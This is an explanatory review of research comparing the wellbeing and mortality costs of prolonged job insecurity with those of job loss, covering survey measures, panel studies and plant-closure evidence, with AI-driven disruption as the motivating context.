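# Prolonged job insecurity versus job loss: the wellbeing costs of AI disruption at work

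## What is being compared, and how it is measured

Job insecurity is a worker's sense that they may lose their job against their will, whether or not they later do. Job loss is the involuntary end of a job, called redundancy in Britain and Australia when the post disappears. Economists, psychologists and epidemiologists have studied both for decades, mostly in recessions and shrinking industries. They have generally found that both harm wellbeing, but disagree about which does more harm. This question matters for artificial intelligence (AI) because software that can do part of many people's work could end some jobs and leave many more workers unsure, for years, whether theirs will last.

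### Three meanings of "worse"

An employer dismisses one worker in March, and she starts another job in November. A second worker keeps his job for five years but expects to lose it the whole time. Suppose that being out of work lowers life satisfaction by 0.9 points on a scale from 0 to 10, and that insecurity lowers it by 0.3. (Both numbers are hypothetical.) In the year of the dismissal, she loses more than he does, because eight months at 0.9 points averages 0.6 over the year, compared with his 0.3. But his losses add up to 1.5 over the five years, while her total is still 0.6.

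That longer count assumes that she recovered fully in November, but she may not have. Scarring is lower wellbeing, health or earnings that remains after an unemployed person has found work again. If she stays only 0.1 points below her old level for fifteen years, her total rises to 2.1 and she is again the worse off of the two. So the ranking of the same two people can depend on whether harm is measured over one year or a working life, and the working-life ranking can depend on the size of a scar that is small in any given year and hard to measure.

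A government, or anyone trying to predict how a country will react to AI, also has to ask how many people are in each position. The harm to a population is:

share affected × loss per person per year × years

This gives the average loss per member of the population; multiplying by the number of people gives the total. The usual unit is the WELLBY, which is one point of life satisfaction for one person for one year. It comes from HM Treasury's *Wellbeing Guidance for Appraisal* (2021), which British officials use to assess spending. They value a WELLBY at £13,000 in 2019 prices and scale down effects that last less than a year, so eight months at 0.9 counted as 0.6 above.

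The formula makes the strong assumption that every person counts equally and so does every point on the scale. What Works Wellbeing's *Wellbeing in policy* (2020) traces this assumption to classical utilitarianism. HM Treasury also lists as a caveat that studies treat a step from 3 to 4 as worth the same as a step from 7 to 8. The assumption matters little in most uses, but it matters a lot here because the comparison sets modest losses for many people against large losses for a few. If falling from 5 to 4 hurts more than falling from 8 to 7, the formula undercounts the harm to people whom job loss has already pushed far down the scale.

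### Asking people about insecurity

One side of the argument starts from the work of the sociologist Brendan Burchell. His *A Temporal Comparison of the Effects of Unemployment and Job Insecurity* (2011) defines job insecurity, much as above, as an employee's perception of how likely they are to lose their job involuntarily in the next six or twelve months. He rejects proxies such as temporary contracts or staff turnover because they match people's own sense of security poorly. He also grants that many more employees worry about losing their jobs than will lose them. That hardly matters for wellbeing, since a groundless fear can still keep someone awake.

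The economist Francis Green notes in *Health effects of job insecurity* (IZA World of Labor) that workers tend to be pessimistic overall, but that those who report a high chance of losing their job are much more likely than others to lose it within the year. Green distinguishes the fear of job loss from the fear of keeping one's employer but ending up in a duller or lower-status post. There is much less evidence about the health effects of the second fear.

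Surveys ask about job insecurity in different ways, and the wording affects the answers. Some ask people to estimate their percentage chance of losing their job, while others ask how worried they are about losing it. Worry overlaps with the distress that researchers want to explain, because anxious people tend to report both. This makes a link between the two easier to find but harder to interpret.

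### The wellbeing scales

Life satisfaction is the simplest measure. The German panel asks, "How satisfied are you with your life, all things considered?", and people answer from 0 to 10. The most common answer is 8. HM Treasury warns that brief or minor events barely affect the answer unless the interview takes place soon afterwards. Life satisfaction can also differ from daily mood. Chan, Bales and colleagues (2026), in *Work, Wellbeing, and Choice*, a review by researchers at Google DeepMind, report that unemployment clearly lowers life satisfaction while day-to-day feelings often stay stable. Insecure workers could show the opposite pattern. Someone with a good salary and a happy family may rate life at 8 and still sleep badly.

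The GHQ-12, the twelve-question form of the General Health Questionnaire, screens for symptoms of anxiety and depression. In Understanding Society's *Self-Completion GHQ Module*, the version in the current British panel, the questions concern how people have felt "over the last few weeks", and the answers compare this with normal, as better than usual, same as usual or less than usual. This suits a sudden shock better than a trouble that has lasted four years, because by then the trouble has become usual.

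Goodchild and Duncan-Jones (1985), in *Chronicity and the General Health Questionnaire*, proposed a different scoring method, arguing that someone who reports losing sleep "no more than usual" may be admitting to a long-standing problem. *An Assessment of the Psychometric Properties of the GHQ-12* lists the common scoring methods, which treat that answer differently. A worker in his fourth year of job insecurity might answer "no more than usual" to the six negatively worded questions and "same as usual" to the six positive ones. The standard method gives him 0 out of 12, the same as someone with no distress, while Goodchild and Duncan-Jones's method gives him 6. The 0-to-36 scale that panel researchers often prefer falls in between. It gives him 12, against 6 for a contented colleague who differs only in answering "not at all" to the negative questions.

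There is clinical evidence that the General Health Questionnaire (GHQ) can understate chronic distress. *Chronic psychiatric distress and the General Health Questionnaire* studied 175 new psychiatric outpatients. Those with chronic complaints had lower average GHQ scores than the rest, although they were just as ill, and the gap disappeared under an alternative scoring method.

Burchell concludes that the GHQ probably exaggerates the first shock of job insecurity and understates the harm of a long spell. The same flaw should affect studies of unemployment. When GHQ scores improve after some months without work, part of the improvement may be because people have come to see their situation as "usual". This is unlikely to be the whole explanation, since Burchell also cites a Swedish study in which cortisol, a stress hormone, rose for the first year of unemployment and then began to recover.

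The SF-36 and its twelve-question version, the SF-12, are general health questionnaires. They cover pain, energy, physical limits and mood, and researchers turn the answers into scores for physical and mental health, often from 0 to 100, where higher is better. Low mental-health scores are associated with depression. The questions ask how often people have felt low or calm, so they are better at detecting long-lasting distress than questions that ask people to compare themselves with their "usual" state. But they only measure health, so a worker who has put off having children or buying a house for fear of redundancy may still score well.

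A point on one of these scales is not equivalent to a point on another. To compare results, researchers often restate them in standard deviations, which measure how widely scores spread across a population. The scales still measure different things, and a GHQ result has to be converted to the 0-to-10 scale, which makes it less certain, before it can be used in the population formula.

### Following the same people

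Most of the evidence comes from household panels. The organisers of a panel draw a representative sample of households, interview the adults in them, and go back to the same people year after year, whatever has happened to them since. These are the main ones:

| Panel | Country and first year | Question on job insecurity | Main wellbeing scales |
|---|---|---|---|
| SOEP (Socio-Economic Panel) | Germany, 1984 | How concerned are you about your job security? | Life satisfaction every year; SF-12 every second year since 2002 |
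| BHPS (British Household Panel Survey), continued by UKHLS, also called Understanding Society | Britain, 1991; UKHLS from 2009 | In the BHPS, satisfaction with job security, from 1 to 7 | GHQ-12 |
| HILDA (Household, Income and Labour Dynamics in Australia) | Australia, 2001 | Workers' own estimate of their chance of losing the job | SF-36 mental health; life satisfaction |

The main advantage of a panel is that it allows a fixed-effects model, a statistical method that compares each person with themselves at other times. If Anna scores 8 in her secure years and 7 in her insecure ones, and Ben scores 5 and 4, each contributes a fall of one point. The method removes the constant three-point gap between them, along with the influence of anything else about them that doesn't change, such as upbringing or temperament.

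Comparing the same person across years does not remove the effects of things that change over time. A divorce, an illness or a bad new manager can make someone unhappy and insecure in the same year, and researchers will attribute the unhappiness to the insecurity unless they have also measured the other cause. The comparison also doesn't rule out reverse causation, in which poor mental health produces the insecurity or the job loss. For example, a worker who becomes depressed may start to miss deadlines and then reasonably fear for the job. The method is also limited for studying prolonged insecurity, because people who report insecurity at every interview have no secure year to compare with and so contribute nothing to the estimate.

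Prolonged insecurity here means insecurity at two or more successive interviews, usually a year or more apart. Panel surveys can miss much of what happens between interviews. A woman who is out of work from March to November will never appear as unemployed if her interviews are every January. If they are every June, she will appear as unemployed at one and employed at the next. Burchell thinks tracking precisely how stress develops would probably take monthly measurements.

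### Reading leads and lags

Researchers line up people's answers by their distance from an event to see when the harm begins and whether it fades. Clark, Diener and colleagues (2008), in *Lags and Leads in Life Satisfaction*, did this with SOEP data from West Germany for 1984 to 2003. Their model for unemployment is:

LSᵢₜ = aᵢ + βXᵢₜ + θ₀U0ᵢₜ + θ₁U1ᵢₜ + … + θ₅U5ᵢₜ + eᵢₜ

LSᵢₜ is the life satisfaction of person *i* in year *t*, and aᵢ is that person's fixed level. X stands for other circumstances such as age, health, income and marriage, and e for whatever is left over. U0 equals 1 if the person is in the first year of unemployment, U1 if in the second, and so on up to U5 for five years or more. The θs are the lags. If they are all about equally negative, life satisfaction drops when unemployment begins and stays low. If they shrink towards zero, there is adaptation, meaning that wellbeing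 returns towards its earlier level while the bad circumstance continues.

Leads measure changes in wellbeing before unemployment. Clark and colleagues identified which employed people would become unemployed within the next one, two, three or four years. Among men, life satisfaction was 0.15 points lower three to four years ahead, 0.08 lower two to three years ahead (too small to distinguish from zero), 0.20 lower one to two years ahead and 0.27 lower in the final year. A fall like this, caused by expecting the job loss, is called an anticipation effect.

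Leads, the estimated changes in wellbeing in the years before unemployment, are a poor measure of job insecurity because they include only people who did become unemployed. People who fear for their jobs for five years and keep them are left out. Some studies also count the drop in wellbeing in the year before a dismissal as part of the harm from job loss, while others count it as part of the harm from insecurity, so adding the two kinds of estimate together counts it twice. A study that uses the year before dismissal as its normal baseline will underestimate the harm from job loss.

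The lags also need care, because Clark and colleagues track two different groups. Their unemployment series follows people only while they remain out of work. Their layoff series follows everyone who lost a job through dismissal or closure, including those who quickly found another. Because the model holds employment status and household income constant, the layoff series measures only the effect of having lost a job beyond the effects of being unemployed and having less money, which leaves out much of the harm. Clark and colleagues also did not correct for people dropping out of the panel. If the worst affected were the most likely to drop out, the true harm is larger than the estimates.

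### Why researchers study plant closures

Some people lose their jobs because they were already unwell. Plant-closure studies avoid this problem by looking at people who lost their jobs because a whole workplace shut or shrank sharply. Healthy and sick workers lost their jobs together, so their own health did not cause the loss, and researchers can compare them with similar workers whose workplaces stayed open. Chan and colleagues regard the evidence from closures and mass layoffs as strong support for the view that unemployment itself does damage, at least in those settings. The SOEP data used by Clark and colleagues could not fully separate closures from individual dismissals until 2001, which is one reason to read their layoff results with some caution.

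Closures have weaknesses of their own. Rumours usually come first, and the workers with the best prospects may leave before the site closes. A big closure also puts many local people out of work at once, which makes new jobs harder to find than after a single dismissal. But workers may feel less shame, because nobody can blame them for losing their jobs.

The effect of insecurity is harder to isolate, because no outside event makes people afraid for their jobs and changes nothing else. Downsizing comes closest. In IZA World of Labor, Green describes a Danish study that identified downsizing from administrative records and followed the same people over time. It confirmed that insecurity damages health. But people who keep their jobs after a downsizing often take on their former colleagues' work too, so some of the harm may come from overload.

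### Four answers

Researchers have drawn four different conclusions from this kind of evidence. Burchell argues that prolonged insecurity does more harm than unemployment, because distress in his British data was still rising a year after insecurity began, whereas studies of unemployed people find that they start to recover within months. A second view is that job loss does more harm. Clark and colleagues support this with their finding that life satisfaction falls steeply when people become unemployed and, especially for men, barely recovers while they remain so. A third view is that the harm depends mainly on re-employment prospects, meaning how easily a person thinks they could find another suitable job. This view draws on the Australian, German and Danish findings that Green reviews for IZA World of Labor. The fourth is that insecurity may do more harm in total because it affects many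 more people, even if each insecure worker loses less than each unemployed one.

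## The case that prolonged job insecurity does more harm

Burchell reads earlier surveys as showing that the gap in anxiety and depression between secure and insecure employees is typically about as wide as the gap between employees and the unemployed. He also holds that distress keeps rising as insecurity continues, which can be for years, while unemployed people start to recover. If he is right on both points, prolonged insecurity eventually does more harm than job loss.

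### Two insecure companies

In the late 1990s Burchell and his colleagues interviewed more than 300 employees at 25 British organisations. The employees rated their job security on a five-point scale and filled in the GHQ-12. Two organisations were by far the most insecure.

One was a financial services company that Burchell calls InsureCo. Its managers told the researchers that they had avoided the redundancies common elsewhere in the industry, though in a major merger "all bets are off". About six weeks later the company announced a merger with a rival of similar size, and staff could see that many jobs would go. The researchers interviewed 24 of them at two branches, about ten days after the announcement at one and three weeks after at the other. The other organisation, CopperCableCo, had made copper cable for 80 years and was losing its market to fibre optics. Machines stood idle, and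 the 19 employees the team interviewed there had feared for their jobs for several years.

The two workforces rated their insecurity almost identically, but InsureCo's staff had the highest average distress of all 25 organisations and the cable workers had much less. The difference was statistically significant (p < 0.005).

Taken alone, this comparison fits poorly with the view that harm builds up, because the people who had worried for years were less distressed. They may have got used to the insecurity, or the GHQ may have missed some of their distress because it is weak at detecting long-standing problems. Burchell also notes that the companies differed in other ways. InsureCo employed mostly office staff, who complained of a heavy workload, while the cable workers were mostly manual. He concludes only tentatively that a sudden loss of security causes a sharp rise in distress.

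### Secure once, then insecure twice

For the longer run, he used yearly interviews from the British household panel (BHPS) from 1991 to 1995, when Britain was recovering from recession. He classed employees as insecure if they rated their satisfaction with their job security 1 to 3 on a seven-point scale (18% at the first interview), medium if they rated it 4 or 5, and secure if they rated it 6 or 7.

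He first compared pairs of interviews a year apart. Insecure workers who had become secure by the next interview had better GHQ scores, and those who were still insecure had worse ones. He then looked at employees who were secure at one interview and insecure at the next two. Their distress rose markedly between the second interview and the third, a statistically significant increase, whereas it should have eased if people learn to live with insecurity. Since the insecurity could have begun at any time between the first two interviews, these workers had been insecure for up to a year at the second interview and for one to two years at the third.

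Burchell combines the two studies into a proposed time course in which distress jumps when the threat appears, partly recedes, and then climbs slowly for at least a year or two, possibly at a growing rate. He assumes that it eventually levels off.

He acknowledges that the evidence for this curve is thin. The evidence for the initial shock comes mainly from two employers. Few BHPS workers fitted the secure-insecure-insecure pattern, so he had to pool three overlapping sets of interviews to get enough of them. He infers the partial recovery, which nobody observed, because the cable workers were calmer than the InsureCo staff and because there must be a fall between a high early peak and a later climb. His analysis also doesn't adjust for other changes in these people's lives, and he asks for corroboration before anyone puts much effort into explaining the curve.

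Some of the rise in distress may also come from the threat getting worse rather than lasting longer, because a worker whose satisfaction with job security fell from 3 to 1 between the second and third interviews counts as insecure at both. A more important problem for the comparison with job loss is that Burchell did not follow unemployed people through the same analysis. He compares the shape of his insecurity curve with the shapes of unemployment curves from other studies, but distress that rises during insecurity can still be lower than distress that falls during unemployment.

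### Two American samples

Burgard, Brand and House (2009), in *Perceived job insecurity and worker health in the United States*, analysed job insecurity and job loss together. They used two national surveys, following 1,507 workers interviewed for Americans' Changing Lives in 1986 and 1989, and 1,216 interviewed for Midlife in the United States in 1995–96 and 2005. In the earlier survey, workers counted as insecure if they thought they were somewhat or very likely to lose their main job involuntarily in the next couple of years. In the later one, workers rated their chances of keeping their job, and those who answered "good", "fair" or "poor" counted as insecure, while those who answered "excellent" or "very good" counted as secure.

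The researchers grouped people by whether they felt insecure at neither interview, only the first, only the second, or both. They compared the groups' health at the second interview, adjusting for health at the first, income, education, smoking, high blood pressure and neuroticism (a lasting tendency to worry). They chose this method over a fixed-effects model to keep the people who were insecure both times in the analysis. Adjusting for earlier health makes the test strict, because workers who felt insecure at the first interview may already have suffered some of the harm, which the adjustment would leave out.

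After these adjustments, insecurity at both interviews was clearly linked with later health, but insecurity at only one was not, apart from one borderline result in the later survey. The table restates the coefficients in standard deviations, with higher figures meaning worse health. For the earlier survey, the job-loss column covers involuntary job losses between the interviews. For the later survey, it covers at least a week of unemployment in the year before the second interview.

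| Survey and outcome | Insecure at both interviews | Job loss or unemployment |
|---|---|---|
| 1986–89, self-rated health | 0.44 | 0.15 |
| 1986–89, depressive symptoms | 0.37 | 0.11 |
| 1995–2005, self-rated health | 0.30 | 0.07 |
| 1995–2005, negative mood | 0.22 | 0.17 |

The insecurity figures are statistically significant in the first three rows, but none of the job-loss figures is. In the earlier survey, persistent insecurity was also more strongly linked to self-rated health than smoking or high blood pressure was.

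These results are the main source of the popular claim that worrying about a job is worse than losing it, as in the Live Science headline *Job Insecurity Worse For Your Health Than Unemployment*. But in that article Burgard describes the comparison more narrowly, as one with people who "had actually lost and regained their jobs recently". The model also holds constant whether someone was working at the second interview, so the job-loss column mostly leaves out the effect of still being out of work. In the later survey, people who were not working in 2005 rated their health 0.34 standard deviations lower than those who were, slightly more than the figure for persistent insecurity. That group includes people who had retired or were too ill to work, so the gap isn't an estimate of the harm from unemployment either.

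The groups were also small: only 85 people in the earlier survey and 35 in the later one were insecure both times. Even the widest gap between the two columns, 0.44 against 0.15, is a little under twice its standard error if the two estimates are independent, just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

The results also depend on how insecurity is defined. Under a looser definition, 30% of the earlier sample counted as persistently insecure, the associations shrank, and the one with depressive symptoms was no longer significant. In the later sample, the looser definition raised the share from 3% to 14% and made the link with negative mood significant. So it is unclear whether mild, widespread worry does the same damage as a real expectation of losing the job.

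### Longer and shorter histories

Another American study, *Chronic job insecurity among automobile workers* (Heaney, Israel and House, 1994), followed 207 workers at one Michigan car factory, who answered questions in 1986 and 1987. Extended insecurity predicted falling job satisfaction and more physical symptoms, beyond what insecurity at either interview alone predicted. In a study of British civil servants by Jane Ferrie and colleagues, which Burgard and colleagues review, the persistently insecure had the worst health, and people who were insecure at only one of two interviews generally fell between them and the never insecure.

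*Histories of Perceived Job Insecurity and Psychological Distress among Older U.S. Adults* (Burgard and Seelye, 2017) is the longest follow-up. It returns to Americans' Changing Lives with 25 years of data, ending in 2011, when the participants were in their fifties or older. *Long-Term Job Insecurity is Depressing*, a summary for general readers in *Contexts*, reports that people who had felt persistently insecure were more depressed in 2011 than those who never had, even after the researchers adjusted for actual job losses and for mental health at the start. It also reports that those who had felt insecure only early or only late in the period were no more depressed than those who never had.

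That is good evidence that a history of insecurity matters separately from a history of job loss, but weaker evidence about continuous worry. Burgard and colleagues state that two of the survey's five rounds, those of 1994 and 2001–02, did not ask about job insecurity. Someone who feared for one job in 1989 and another in 2011 could therefore count as persistently insecure even if they felt secure for the two decades in between.

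Mark Tausig and Rudy Fenwick found no link between insecurity, or a change in it, and later distress among American full-time workers in 1973 and 1977, on either side of a recession. Burgard and colleagues coded insecurity the same way in their own data and still found a link, so the coding doesn't explain the disagreement. They suggest that the period or the health measures may explain it. Age may also matter. Glavin (2015), in *Perceived Job Insecurity and Health*, followed 1,065 Americans and found that persistent insecurity harmed health, but least among workers aged 18 to 34.

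### Why waiting might wear people down

Burchell and Burgard et al. give similar explanations. When someone loses a job, other people know about it, institutions exist to deal with it, and the next steps are obvious, such as claiming benefits and applying for work. Insecurity is private, and Burgard et al. argue that an insecure worker can't take practical steps against a loss that may never come and has no agency to turn to in the meantime.

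Burchell also argues that prolonged job insecurity can make planning harder than unemployment does. Someone newly unemployed doesn't know how long they will be out of work or how to budget for it. After some months, life becomes more predictable, even if only because they now plan on staying unemployed for a while. An insecure employee may never reach that point, because they have no clear date from which to start again and each round of redundancies renews the threat. Those who remain may also feel guilty about colleagues who went. Burchell draws on the psychologists Richard Lazarus and Susan Folkman, who argue that prolonged strain wears down people's capacity to cope. He also suggests that a long threat to someone's occupation can unsettle their sense of who they are.

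This explanation fits the idea that distress rises with time, but neither Burchell nor Burgard and colleagues measured coping or planning, so the evidence for it is indirect. It also understates what insecure workers can do, since many can look for another job, retrain or save. People who stay insecure for five years may be those who could not leave insecure work, perhaps because of poor health or few qualifications, and being stuck could cause part of what looks like exhaustion. Burgard and colleagues leave open whether insecure workers who change jobs voluntarily do better than those who stay.

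### Later tests in Canada, Sweden and Germany

Watson and Osberg (2017), in *Healing and/or breaking?*, made the idea of exhaustion testable with two models. In their healing model, a period of insecurity adds an amount *s* to a person's distress, and a fraction *h* of what remains heals in each later period. After one period s(1 − h) remains, and after two, s(1 − h)². In their breaking-point model, the shocks compound, so *n* insecure periods in a row add more than n × s.

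Researchers interviewed 1,775 men and 1,883 women in Canada every two years between 2000 and 2009. Men who had been insecure in their jobs only at the previous interview were 0.19 standard deviations more distressed than men who had been secure throughout. The difference was 0.26 for men who had been insecure at the last three interviews and 0.29 for those insecure at the last four. Men who had been insecure repeatedly but were secure at the previous interview showed no lasting effect. Women showed no lasting effect under any pattern of insecurity.

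The effect on men in Watson and Osberg's study seems gentler than the breaking point they describe after three interviews. Being insecure at four interviews in a row harmed men about one and a half times as much as being insecure at a single recent one, whereas compounding in the strict sense would require more than four times as much harm. Men insecure at exactly the last two interviews were not measurably worse off, which is odd if harm builds steadily. The study also can't show whether insecurity is worse than job loss, because it counts people without work as insecure.

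*Exploring the link between perceived job insecurity and sickness absence* (Blomqvist, Högnäs and colleagues, 2025) matched Swedish workers' survey answers to official records of sick leave of at least 14 days for depression, anxiety and stress-related illness, so its outcome doesn't depend on self-reports. Over the next two years, about 4.5% of newly insecure workers took such leave, against 3.0% of those who stayed secure. Among workers who were already insecure, the figures were 5.0% if the insecurity continued and 4.3% if it ended. Both differences are in the direction Burchell would expect, but neither was statistically significant, and the second comparison had only 426 observations of people who stayed insecure. The study therefore doesn't confirm the effect, but it isn't strong evidence against it either.

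Reverse causation is a concern in the same Swedish survey. *Reciprocal longitudinal associations between job insecurity and depressive symptoms* (Lindberg, Rajaleid and colleagues, 2026) found that, among workers over 35, depressive symptoms predicted later insecurity more strongly than insecurity predicted later symptoms.

The best test so far of whether harm accumulates comes from Germany. *Short- and long-term health effects of job insecurity* (Mikucka, Arránz Becker and Wolf, 2025) follows 12,624 people from the Socio-Economic Panel, each for at least nine years between 2002 and 2020. Fixed-effects models rely on change within each person, so they usually can't measure the effect of worry that is constant from year to year. This study instead counts the yearly interviews so far in which a person reported being worried about their job, and that count rises even for someone who is worried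 every year. The model can therefore separate the effect of current worry from that of past worry.

Current worry lowered mental health by 1.9 points on a scale from 0 to 100. Most of that loss disappeared as soon as the worry ended, but one year of worry left a lasting loss of about 0.4 points, four years left 1.3, and fourteen left 2.2. So damage does build up, as Burchell argued, and it outlasts the insecurity. But each further year adds less, whereas he thought the decline might be speeding up. Mikucka and colleagues suggest that people become desensitised. On their estimates, a worker's second straight year of worry is only about 0.3 points worse than the first, or 0.02 standard deviations, which is far from a marked deterioration. They measured mental health with the SF-12, so the flaw in the GHQ can't have hidden a steeper decline. Their definition of worry might have, since it includes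 people who were only "somewhat concerned", and severe worry did more damage, both at the time and afterwards.

In the same model, unemployment does roughly twice the harm of insecurity. It brings a loss of 4.6 points while it lasts, and each year of it adds a larger further loss than a year of insecurity does. A worker's predicted loss in a fourteenth year of insecurity is about 4.1 points, compared with 5.2 in a first year of unemployment. This undercuts Burchell's initial claim about the size of the harm, at least for Germany and on this scale.

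Unemployment has the larger predicted effect per year, but that does not settle whether it does more harm than job insecurity over a working life. Summed over the years, the predicted loss in wellbeing is about 5.2 points for one year of unemployment, 4.9 for two years of worry about losing a job, and nearly 8 for three years of worry. Two years of unemployment add up to almost 11 points, which is about the same as four years of worry. These sums assume that the unemployed person returns to a job that feels secure. If the new job feels insecure, the harm from that worry adds to the harm from the job loss.

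## The case that losing a job does more harm

The German calculations count only mental health and exclude anyone who died before they could be surveyed. People who think job loss does more harm say this leaves out most of the damage. In their view, unemployment hurts more than insecurity in any given year and doesn't get easier with time. Some of the harm also remains after people find new work. Workers who lose long-held jobs earn less for a decade or more and tend to die sooner.

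### Whether unemployment gets easier

Burchell's argument depends on unemployed people starting to recover within months. Set-point theory in psychology gives some reason to expect this. According to the theory, each person has a usual level of satisfaction and drifts back to it after good or bad events.

Clark and colleagues found that life satisfaction drifted back towards its earlier level after most of the events they studied in the German panel. People who lost a husband or wife rated their lives about a point lower in the first year, the largest fall, but had mostly recovered after two years. Unemployment was the exception. Men who stayed out of work were 0.76 points less satisfied in the first year, 0.78 in the second, 0.59 in the third, 0.67 in the fourth and 0.85 in the fifth. The researchers concluded that unemployment "starts off bad and pretty much stays bad".

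Those figures compare unemployed men with men outside the labour force, who scored 0.23 lower than men in work. Going from a job into unemployment therefore lowered a man's life satisfaction by about one point out of ten, and a woman's by about 0.55. The shortfalls in men's life satisfaction over the last four years before unemployment add up to 0.70, so a man lost more in his first year without a job than in the four years leading up to it. This isn't a full test of prolonged insecurity, because those four years include men who did not expect to become unemployed.

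The flat line is also less certain in the later years because few Germans stayed unemployed that long. The fifth-year figure for men comes from only 39 observations. Women's losses shrank to about 0.34 in the second and third years. After four years they were too small to distinguish from zero, but that result comes from only 60 observations.

Timing may partly explain how this fits with the older claim that distress eases after some months. Clark and colleagues interviewed people only once a year, so they could not see a sharp shock that partly faded by the sixth month and then stopped fading. They can rule out a full recovery, at least for men.

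Another part may be that people's feelings and their judgements of how life is going recover at different speeds. *The Emotional Timeline of Unemployment* (von Scheve, Esche and Schupp, 2013) used the German panel to track how often people felt angry, anxious, happy or sad. People who lost their jobs felt unpleasant emotions more often, but only for a short time. The version published in 2016 again found that emotions changed for a shorter time than life satisfaction, which did not recover.

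That can't be the whole explanation, though. Clark and Georgellis later studied the British panel using the GHQ-12 and also found little recovery among people who stayed unemployed, according to the review in Bargain, Hérault and Nettle (2026), *Job Loss and Mental Health*. This result is harder for Burchell to dismiss, since the GHQ's flaw makes long-lasting trouble look like recovery. Chan and colleagues go further and conclude from meta-analyses that the harm grows the longer someone is out of work.

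The usual explanation goes back to the 1930s, when the social psychologist Marie Jahoda and her colleagues studied Marienthal, a small Austrian community with mass unemployment. They found that people became passive and tired almost as soon as they lost their jobs. Jahoda later argued that, besides money, a job provides status, social contact, activity, a shared purpose and a structure for the day, and that unemployed people struggle to find these elsewhere. An insecure worker may fear losing these benefits but still has them. Status seems to matter a good deal, since Chan and colleagues report that unemployed people can become happier on reaching retirement age, even if neither their income nor their routine changes.

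### When people find work again

The same four researchers had already used the German panel to study whether a new job undoes the harm. In *Unemployment Alters the Set Point for Life Satisfaction*, Lucas, Clark and colleagues (2004) followed more than 24,000 people over 15 years. Life satisfaction fell sharply when people became unemployed and then moved back towards its old level, but on average it did not fully recover, even after they found work. In the working-paper version, Lucas and colleagues report that people who had been unemployed before reacted just as badly to a new spell.

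This is the main evidence that unemployment has a lasting effect on life satisfaction, and it is weaker than the evidence on the effect of being unemployed. An average that falls short of full recovery could mean that everyone is slightly worse off, or that most people recover and a few never do. The 2008 results from Clark and colleagues also do not fit well with a lasting effect. Men who had been dismissed, or whose workplace had closed, were 0.25 points less satisfied in the first year and 0.20 in the second, beyond the effect of being unemployed. From the third year there was no measurable difference. Leaving income and health out of the model did not change the pattern.

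One likely reason for the mismatch is that many laid-off people found another job quickly and were never unemployed at a survey interview. If so, the scar comes from time spent out of work, and a worker who moves straight into another job may escape it. More recently, Bargain and colleagues found that Australians who got new jobs after redundancy recovered completely, which is evidence against a scar of any kind.

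### Deaths after closures and mass layoffs

The strongest evidence for this view comes from official records of deaths, which don't depend on how people answer questions about their feelings.

Sullivan and von Wachter (2009), in *Job Displacement and Mortality*, matched unemployment-insurance records for a 5% sample of Pennsylvania workers to national death records up to 2006. They studied men who had worked mainly for the same employer from 1974 to 1979, at firms with at least 50 staff. A man counted as having lost his job in a mass layoff if he left between 1980 and 1986 and his firm's workforce in the following year was at least 30% below its peak. The comparison group was similar men who had not lost their jobs in this way, including those who stayed at the shrinking firms and those who left firms that weren't shrinking.

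In the year after a layoff, the death rate was 50–100% higher than expected without the layoff. The gap then narrowed, but 20 years later the rate was still 10–15% higher. Men who lost their jobs close to retirement were hardly affected.

Sullivan and von Wachter tested whether the rise in deaths could be explained by firms laying off their sickest workers. They compared everyone who had worked at a firm with a mass layoff, whether or not they lost their job, with everyone at stable firms. A firm's choice of whom to dismiss can't affect that comparison. After they adjusted for only about 30% of the workers having lost jobs because of the layoffs, the rise in deaths was similar to their estimate for laid-off workers.

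A man whose death rate is 10–15% above normal has about the same risk of dying as a man 1 to 1.5 years older, because adult death rates rise by roughly 9 or 10% with each year of age. Sullivan and von Wachter reach the same range by a more careful method, estimating that a man who loses his job at 40 loses 1.0 to 1.5 years of life if the higher rate lasts for the rest of his life. The records cover only part of that time, since a man who was 40 in 1980 was 66 when they ended, but the researchers say their result does not depend on how far they extend the estimates.

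If that figure is right, the loss of life outweighs almost any effect measured on the wellbeing scales. Someone who rates their life at 7 out of 10 and dies a year early loses 7 points of life satisfaction for one year, if a score of 0 is no better than being dead. An insecure worker losing the hypothetical 0.3 points a year used earlier would take more than 23 years to lose as much. The comparison also assumes that insecurity doesn't itself shorten lives.

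The Danish evidence covers many more people. In *Effect of Job Loss Due to Plant Closure on Mortality and Hospitalisation*, Browning and Heinesen (2011) used records for everyone living in Denmark between 1980 and 2006. They identified 33,070 men aged 20 to 60, in steady full-time work, whose plants closed between 1986 and 2002. The comparison group came from plants that weren't shrinking and would not close for at least five years. The researchers weighted this group to match the men whose plants closed on about 50 characteristics, including earnings, industry and past stays in hospital.

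| Years since the November before closure | Deaths per 1,000 men, plant closed | Deaths per 1,000 men, comparison group | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.6 | 2.0 | 84% |
| 4 | 13.7 | 10.1 | 36% |
| 10 | 40.2 | 34.2 | 17% |
| 20 | 116.7 | 105.6 | 10% |

The percentages shrink because men in both groups die as they age, but the number of extra deaths keeps growing, from about 2 per 1,000 after one year to 11 after 20. So closures did more than bring forward deaths by a few years. Added up year by year, the gap amounts to an average loss of only about six weeks of life per man over those 20 years. Most of the 1.0 to 1.5 years estimated for Pennsylvania must therefore come from deaths in old age, where the assumption that the effect lasts matters most.

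The causes of death make the result more believable. The risk of dying from heart and circulatory disease more than doubled in the first year, and the risk of suicide quadrupled, though that estimate is based on 15 deaths. Deaths involving alcohol and mental illness also rose, while deaths from cancer, which a sudden shock is unlikely to cause so soon, did not rise by a statistically significant amount. Over four years, circulatory disease was involved in more than half of the extra deaths and suicide in about one in seven.

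In Sweden, Eliason and Storrie (2009) studied workers whose workplaces closed in the late 1980s. As Browning and Heinesen summarise it, men had a higher risk of death, including from suicide and alcohol-related disease, for the first four years but not after that. Adding detailed information on the workers' earlier health and occupations did not change the estimates. Separately, Eliason and Storrie found no increase in men's hospital treatment for mental illness, whereas the Danish researchers found a large one.

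Other researchers found little or no harm. Sullivan and von Wachter cite a Finnish study by Martikainen, Mäki and Jäntti (2007) that found no extra deaths after job loss, and a Norwegian one that found a somewhat higher risk. An earlier Danish study by Browning, Danø and Heinesen (2006) found no effect on hospital admissions for stress-related diseases of the circulatory and digestive systems. That result is easier to explain, because the study looked at admissions rather than deaths. In their larger study, Browning and Heinesen also found no clear rise in admissions for circulatory disease, even though deaths from it rose. They suggest that the stress of losing a job may mainly make the disease more severe in people who would have had it anyway.

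Sample size explains some of the remaining differences. Few men of working age die in any given year, so a study needs many men to detect even a large increase in deaths. The Swedish estimates were increases of about 20% for circulatory disease and 40% for cancer, and neither was statistically distinguishable from zero.

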